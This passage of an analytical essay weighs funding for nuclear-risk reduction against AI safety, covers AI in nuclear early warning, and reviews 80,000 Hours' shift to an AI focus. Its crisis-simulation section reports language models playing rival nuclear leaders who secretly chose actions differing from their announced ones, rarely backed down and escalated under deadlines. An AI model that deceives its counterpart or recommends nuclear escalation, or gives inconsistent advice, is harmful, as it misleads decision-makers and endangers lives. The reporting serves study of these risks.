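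Governments do some of this work too. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, plans for what to do if deterrence fails, but secrecy makes its spending impossible to measure. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Founders Pledge that the government's interest is a reason for outsiders to get involved, because policy is easier to change on a subject officials already care about. He thought ideology kept others away, because people on the left fear that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help justify new weapons, and people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove.

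The main objection is that preparing for nuclear war could make one seem winnable or survivable, so leaders would be more willing to risk it. Founders Pledge replies that wars can start by accident whatever leaders believe, and that civil defence might discourage an attacker by making the results of an attack less certain. But it also cites research suggesting that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control a nuclear war, and that this doubt discourages China's leaders from even limited use of nuclear weapons. A project that persuaded them otherwise could do harm by weakening that restraint.

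If a programme lowers the chance that a first use of nuclear weapons leads to all-out war from 50% to 40%, it reduces the overall chance of all-out war unless it also makes first use at least 25% more likely. A public campaign claiming that nuclear wars can stay limited could conceivably have that effect, but a hotline or a plan for growing food without much sunlight almost certainly wouldn't. The objection is a good reason to be careful about publicising research on limited war, but it doesn't give funders much reason to reject the whole field.

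### AI in early warning and command

AI could influence a nuclear decision without controlling the weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information for commanders. One of the plan's five priorities is to connect nuclear command and communications to that network.

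Better analysis might help leaders recognise a false alarm or give them more time to decide, but it could also create false alarms. In the 1980s the Soviet Union's RYaN programme tried to predict a Western attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Founders Pledge points out that a modern version would have no real surprise nuclear attacks to learn from, so its developers could not easily tell whether its warnings were reliable.

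*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges rule out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but AI can still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. A president who has ten minutes to act on an AI system's summary may have little chance to question it.

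### Crisis simulations with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

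No model gave in or withdrew, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models showed little sign of a taboo against using nuclear weapons, although full strategic attacks were rare. Deadlines also changed how they played. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it escalated much more readily and won six of eight.

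The games are weak evidence of what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat it as a contest, and the rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents. The study also had no human players for comparison.

Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger but simpler test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these recommendations were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

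The more worrying result is that the answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. A military buyer who tested such a model once could easily misjudge what it would recommend in a crisis. Seven of the eight models were also most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea, though the test can't show whether that was a bias or a reasonable response to the country's position. Independent groups can repeat the test on new models, which gives funders something inexpensive to support.

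### Hidden weapons, cyberattacks and time pressure

Nuclear powers deter attacks partly by keeping some weapons where an enemy can't find them, so that they can strike back after being hit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make submarines and missiles much easier to locate. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of finding each of four submarines at sea, it will find all four about 6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, that figure rises to about 66%. A country that feared this might keep its missiles ready to launch at the first sign of an attack, even if its submarines were still safe. The paper relies on argument and doesn't show that AI can already find submarines or missiles.

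AI-assisted cyberattacks could cause similar fears. If a country's warning system stops working, its leaders may not know whether the cause is a fault, spying or the start of an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI can carry out real intrusions, but a military command network should be much harder to enter than a commercial website. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that autonomous weapons might physically destroy command systems before a country could respond.

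Leaders may also have less time to decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how faster and stealthier weapons could let an attacker destroy a country's command system before anyone orders a response. A few strategists see this as an argument for automated retaliation, like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, because an enemy would know that a surprise attack couldn't prevent retaliation. But a false alarm could then start a war that no human could stop. Payne cites experiments suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them, which gives governments a reason to build such systems. Founders Pledge thinks people have exaggerated the threat from hypersonic missiles, so the pressure to automate may be weaker than advocates suggest.

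Competition to build advanced AI could cause a war. If one country seemed close to developing AI that could disarm its rivals, those rivals might threaten or attack it first. *Against racing to AGI* treats nuclear instability as one reason for countries not to race. Founders Pledge funds talks between rival powers, which could therefore reduce nuclear risk even when they are about AI. It also funds measures meant to build trust over military AI.

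None of these papers estimates how much AI adds to the yearly chance of nuclear war. Funders have reason to study particular dangers from AI, such as unreliable advice or false warnings, but they don't yet have grounds to multiply existing estimates of nuclear risk by any particular number.

### The case against more money

Governments make the decisions about nuclear weapons and have far more money than philanthropic funders. The United States plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over ten years, and its civilian budget for reducing nuclear risks is about $2.3 billion a year (Longview Philanthropy). If a philanthropic dollar had the same effect as a government dollar, MacArthur's departure would have reduced the total by less than 1% and made little noticeable difference.

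The argument for philanthropy is that it pays for things governments can't or won't do. Longview's examples include the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and helped shape the 1963 test ban treaty. Philanthropists also supported the early work behind the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. These successes are impressive, but Longview chose them to attract donors, and they don't show how often similar projects fail. The collapse of the Soviet Union also gave Nunn-Lugar a rare opportunity.

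Results are hard to measure, as MacArthur found. Funders can't always tell whether a project helps or hurts. Founders Pledge warns, for example, that a country with fewer weapons might aim them at cities instead of military targets, so disarmament could make a war deadlier. It responds by spreading money over different kinds of work. Donors can also check smaller results, such as whether two governments open a hotline and answer it in a crisis. AI safety funders face much the same difficulty, so it isn't a good reason to prefer AI.

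The low chance that nuclear war would cause extinction is a stronger objection for some donors. Founders Pledge found no nuclear winter researchers who think even a severe nuclear winter would be likely to kill everyone directly. In the comments under Todd's post, one reader estimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, more than 800,000 times lower than the figure they inferred from Ord's estimate. Another argued that survivors might never recover because earlier generations had used up the most accessible resources. Ord replied that rebuilding would probably be easier and faster the second time. Toma cites the worry that after a nuclear war, frightened governments might rely on AI in ways that made misalignment more dangerous. A donor who cares only about extinction and finds none of this convincing should spend the money elsewhere.

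For everyone else, the possible death toll is very large compared with what the field spends. The superforecasters' 4% chance that nuclear weapons will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 implies at least 32 million deaths on average, or about 400,000 a year. If all of the field's $45 million a year reduced that toll by 1%, each life saved would cost about $11,000. If it reduced the toll by only 0.1%, each would cost about $110,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the next $45 million would probably do less good than the first.

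A funder that wants to test this doesn't have to hire its own nuclear experts, because Longview Philanthropy already has four full-time nuclear grantmakers. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium's first round drew over $68 million in promising proposals but awarded only $5.4 million. Another $20 million would pay for about 44 more projects of average size. Longview is asking for donations, so a funder should check Longview's judgment of which proposals are promising. The consortium has published data on who applied and how it chose the winners, and a funder could ask to read a sample of the rejected proposals.

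## When an organisation should move entirely to AI

A foundation can move $10 million from nuclear risk to AI safety in one board meeting, but a team of arms control experts would need years to become equally good at AI work. An organisation considering a switch therefore has to weigh the skills, contacts and audience it would lose. The best-documented switch is that of 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good. In early 2025 it shifted its active effort to AI.

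### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but some of its programmes gave AI much more attention than others did. The main reason it gave for the change was that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier. It also said that laws and norms for AI were still forming, so people who entered the field soon could help shape them. It had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first.

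According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours is keeping its old articles and podcasts online, and its job board still lists roles in other fields if they meet a higher bar. It does little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It cut back new articles more than job listings because adding a listing takes little staff time, while an article on farm animals takes the place of one on AI.

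Biosecurity and nuclear work stay in scope where they affect how the arrival of AGI goes. The focus of 80,000 Hours (2026) now includes AI-enabled biological risks, misaligned AI and extreme concentration of power. The change was more visible in its podcast, where only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 concentrated on AI, and staff expected about 80% to do so over the following two years.

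### The objections and the replies

Many readers worried about losing a neutral place to start. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than any other source (80,000 Hours). One reader, who had managed the French translation of its career guide, said he would have skipped a website about AI careers. He came for general advice, later decided that existential risk was a top priority, and gave the largest part of his previous year's donations to AI. A narrower website could therefore turn away some people who would later have supported AI safety.

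Suppose a general website attracts 1,000 people and 5% of them go on to work on AI. An AI website that attracts only 600 people does better only if more than 8.3% of them go on to work on AI. Staff accepted they would probably lose some people, but thought the change was worth it. They hoped to attract older readers and others who respond to urgency. They also said their purpose was to solve pressing problems and had never been to recruit for effective altruism.

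An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice. But the organiser's group had already felt uncomfortable presenting it as a general adviser when it leaned so heavily towards AI. Another reader thought the announcement was an improvement because people could now see where the advice would lead.

Others asked how 80,000 Hours' reputation would fare if AI progress stalled. In the discussion of its announcement, a staff member replied that its reputation might well suffer, but that slower progress would probably be better for the world. The reply is honest, but it gives people who work on other causes little reassurance. If AI progress stalls, more people will need good advice about pandemics and nuclear war, and they may be less willing to take it from an adviser that was wrong about AI. 80,000 Hours can limit the damage by telling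 readers how uncertain its forecasts are, which it said it would do.

One critic thought the change reflected too much optimism about AI. He argued that nobody knows a safe way to build AGI, and that 80,000 Hours had already done harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies. Staff replied that they were less pessimistic and that research on a global pause was within their new focus, though one of them doubted the world would agree to stop. If the critic is right about the companies, some work that counts as "AI safety" does more harm than good, and choosing the wrong kind is a greater risk for an organisation that has moved entirely to AI.

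### What the later reviews report

In a review published in September 2025, 80,000 Hours said the change "has gone well internally", with more energy among staff. People had already spent more than twice as many hours with its content in 2025 as in the whole of 2024, mostly because of video. Its first long film, about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had 5.1 million views. This growth is weak evidence for the change of focus, because 80,000 Hours had decided to start a video programme in mid-2024. It also warned that the review was more positive than a fuller one would have been.

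Jobs filled are a better measure than views. Between 2023 and mid-2025, the headhunting team ran 491 searches for employers and learned of 24 people whose placement it had influenced. By August 2026, De Santis had reported more than 40 people placed since the start of 2025, and 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. AI tools account for much of the increase in searches. A search that had taken staff two to five hours could take them as little as five minutes with these tools, although the team later put more human work back in because it thought a few excellent searches were worth more than many good ones.

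The job board's results were mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports about 181 new placements, based on a survey of 91 employers. The employers were as satisfied as the year before but were getting more weak applicants.

These figures leave out the careers that people would have started in other fields under the old approach, so they can't show whether the change did more good than harm. Outsiders also have less information than they used to, because 80,000 Hours has replaced its in-depth reviews with short updates every six months (80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*).

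### Why Coefficient Giving kept its other programmes

Coefficient Giving shares much of 80,000 Hours' concern about AI, but it expanded its AI work without closing its other programmes. In 2025 it increased its total giving by more than 50%, launched two new funds, and directed about a third of its giving to AI safety. An organisation growing that fast can change the balance between its programmes by hiring, without retraining its existing specialists in areas such as malaria.

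80,000 Hours had about 37 staff and contractors in 2024, and a website can give only one message the most prominent place. The organisation's staff felt the site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. A funder has less of this problem, because a malaria grant doesn't make an AI grant less convincing.

A funder can also move its money to another field without reducing its value, but its staff may be less useful there. Some adapt well. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, joined to research global public health and was a bit sceptical of its interest in subjects such as AI, according to Smith. But if Coefficient moved every malaria specialist to AI, it would lose expertise it would need if it later reversed the decision.

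### A test for switching

A team can compare what it would gain each year with the one-off cost of moving. Let a be the value of AI work relative to its present work, for the same amount of skilled effort. Let k be the share of its productivity that the team keeps, C the switching cost in years of present output, and T the number of years left in which the work matters. The team should switch if

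(a × k − 1) × T > C

Suppose AI work does three times as much good as biosecurity work. A biosecurity team that switched would keep half its productivity, so it would do 1.5 times as much good each year as it does now. Switching would also set it back by 1.5 years of present output in retraining, hiring and lost contacts. Over four years the team would gain two years of present output, which is more than the setback, so it should switch. Over two years it would gain only one, so it should stay in biosecurity.

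| Years left | How many times as valuable AI work must be for this team to switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5 |
| 2 | More than 3.5 |
| 4 | More than 2.75 |
| 10 | More than 2.3 |

Short timelines make AI work more urgent, but they also leave less time to make up for what an organisation loses by moving. Anyone who argues that a team must switch because only two years remain has to believe AI work is worth far more than the team's present work. 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" after January 2026, because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. The later dates make its move to AI less urgent but give it longer to make up for those losses.

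The answer depends heavily on how many skills transfer. If the biosecurity team kept only a third of its productivity, it would gain nothing by moving, however much time it had. 80,000 Hours probably kept far more than half, because interviewing, editing and advising are much the same on any subject and its staff already knew a lot about AI. If it kept 90% and its other numbers matched the biosecurity team's, it would have made up for what it lost by moving after about 11 months.

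Teams also become more productive as they learn the new work. If the biosecurity team worked at half its old productivity in the first year and three-quarters in the second, it would gain 1.75 over the two years, which is enough to justify moving.

Most of the evidence on how hard it is to change fields comes from studies of scientists. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that it takes a lot of money to get a scientist to change topic even slightly. But the extra cost may be worth paying, because the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional research. A recommendation from someone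 who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, which suggests that a team should find respected partners in AI before it moves.

Other research has found that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier subjects. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data but says there may be other explanations, such as the timing of rewards. People who change subject may also differ from those who stay. A biosecurity team can't get a number for the formula from this research. It would learn more by lending two people to an AI project for six months and seeing how they get on.

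### Specialised organisations in a diversified field

A field can be diversified even if every organisation in it works on only one risk. Suppose ten teams want to divide their effort equally between AI and biosecurity. A team that works on one subject produces one unit of work, and a team that works on both produces a fifth less because its staff have to follow two subjects. Ten mixed teams would produce 8 units, while five AI teams and five biosecurity teams would produce 10 with the same balance between the causes.

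This reasoning fails if every organisation moves at once. Suppose there are 20 AI teams and ten biosecurity teams, returns are logarithmic, and another AI team does three times as much good as another biosecurity team. A biosecurity team that would keep half its productivity does more good by moving. But once three have moved, the remaining seven, who would also keep half their productivity, do more good where they are, even if moving takes no time or money. If all ten do the calculation at the same time without consulting each other, they will all move.

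Several organisations in effective altruism narrowed their focus around the same time. A student who wrote about the 80,000 Hours announcement noted that BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses, had also moved away from biosecurity and towards AI. Others kept a broad focus, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events. It said it would continue to promote general principles and could help fill some of the gaps.

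A departure also does more damage if the organisation was the only one of its kind. One commenter suggested that an organisation has a special duty to serve every cause if it runs something that naturally has few competitors, such as the movement's main online forum. He thought career advice was different, because Probably Good gives broad advice and Animal Advocacy Careers covers work for animals. But another reader thought that newer, smaller projects couldn't soon replace 80,000 Hours, which had spent 13 years building its audience and search ranking.

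The gap in advice is clearest for biosecurity and nuclear careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours itself suggested that somebody start an organisation to advise on them. It could have made this easier by giving a year's warning, much as the MacArthur Foundation gave its nuclear grantees time to find other funders.

Two commenters also debated whether others could sooner fill a gap in general careers advice or one in AI careers advice. One argued that the world needs a careers adviser that covers every cause, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious choice. The other replied that the world also needs an excellent adviser on AI careers, and that only 80,000 Hours could become one quickly. If advice on AI careers does three times as much good per year as general advice, 80,000 Hours should move to AI unless the general gap would take more than three times as long to fill as the AI gap. Nobody in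 the debate had an estimate of either time, but the people running Probably Good could likely make one.

### Partial moves and separate brands

Some members of a team may be able to switch usefully while others can't. In a biosecurity group of ten, two data analysts might keep all their productivity in AI work, while eight virologists might keep only a quarter of theirs. If AI work is worth three times as much, each analyst who moved would do three times as much good, but each virologist who moved would do only 75% as much, so only the analysts should move.

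A team can also change its projects without leaving its field. Suppose the biosecurity team in the earlier example starts testing whether AI systems can help people evade DNA screening. If this is worth 1.5 times its present work, uses all its skills and takes three months to set up, during which the team produces nothing, the team gains 0.5 years of its present output each year. It would gain as much by moving fully into AI, but it would take three years to make up the lost output instead of six months. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that other organisations consider projects that bring benefits sooner, whatever their cause. It doesn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

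Several readers wanted 80,000 Hours to keep a small general service under its old name and start a new brand for AI. Its staff considered a second website but leaned against it, because a new site would take a lot of work and they thought the change was urgent. The growth of its separate YouTube channel, AI in Context, weakens this argument somewhat. The channel launched in July 2025 and by September had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the main channel. A website that relies on search engines might well have grown more slowly, though.

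If an organisation keeps its old name after moving entirely to AI, others may not notice the gap it has left. One reader pointed out that people might assume 80,000 Hours still covered careers in global health, and so not start a replacement. 80,000 Hours has kept its name and its general career guide, whose latest edition has two new chapters on AI. This preserves some of the old entry point, but also makes the reader's warning more relevant.

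### Conditions for turning back

80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would look for signs that its plan was going wrong, and would need fairly strong reasons to change it. Its 2026 strategy says it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but doesn't say what evidence would convince it. One forum reader had asked for a firmer commitment, such as returning to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount or if models failed a stated test by 2030.

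A high bar for turning back is reasonable, because a team that returns loses work to a second move. With ten years left, the biosecurity team should move to AI if AI work is worth more than 2.3 times its old work. Assume that if it returned, it would regain its old productivity but again lose the equivalent of 1.5 years of its old work. It should then go back only if AI work is worth less than 1.7 times its old work. Between 1.7 and 2.3, it should stay wherever it is.

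An organisation should state its bar for reconsidering a move to AI, even if that bar is high. Staff who have spent three years on AI will have new colleagues and reputations to protect, and they can explain away each missed forecast by moving the expected date back a little. 80,000 Hours had good reasons to revise its dates in 2026, but outsiders can't tell how many more such revisions would make it reconsider.

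Either of the reader's two conditions could be misleading. A financial crash could cause investment to collapse while research continued, and a model could pass the chosen test without being able to do much practical work. An organisation could use the conditions to trigger a review by people outside its AI team, instead of an automatic return.

An organisation could more easily judge conditions closer to its own work. In 2025 the main limit on 80,000 Hours' headhunting was the number of good jobs to fill. By August 2026 the main limit was the quality of its candidate database, and about half the people employers eventually hired had never been in that database. If a shortage of good jobs became the main limit again for a full year, extra effort on AI careers would probably be achieving less, and 80,000 Hours could move some staff to biosecurity careers.

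The organisation could also say when it would return to a field it had left. For example, it could promise to bring back one biosecurity adviser if, by the end of 2027, nobody else was advising at least 200 people a year on biosecurity careers. It would need someone who still knew the field to do this, so it should retain at least one person with that knowledge from the start.
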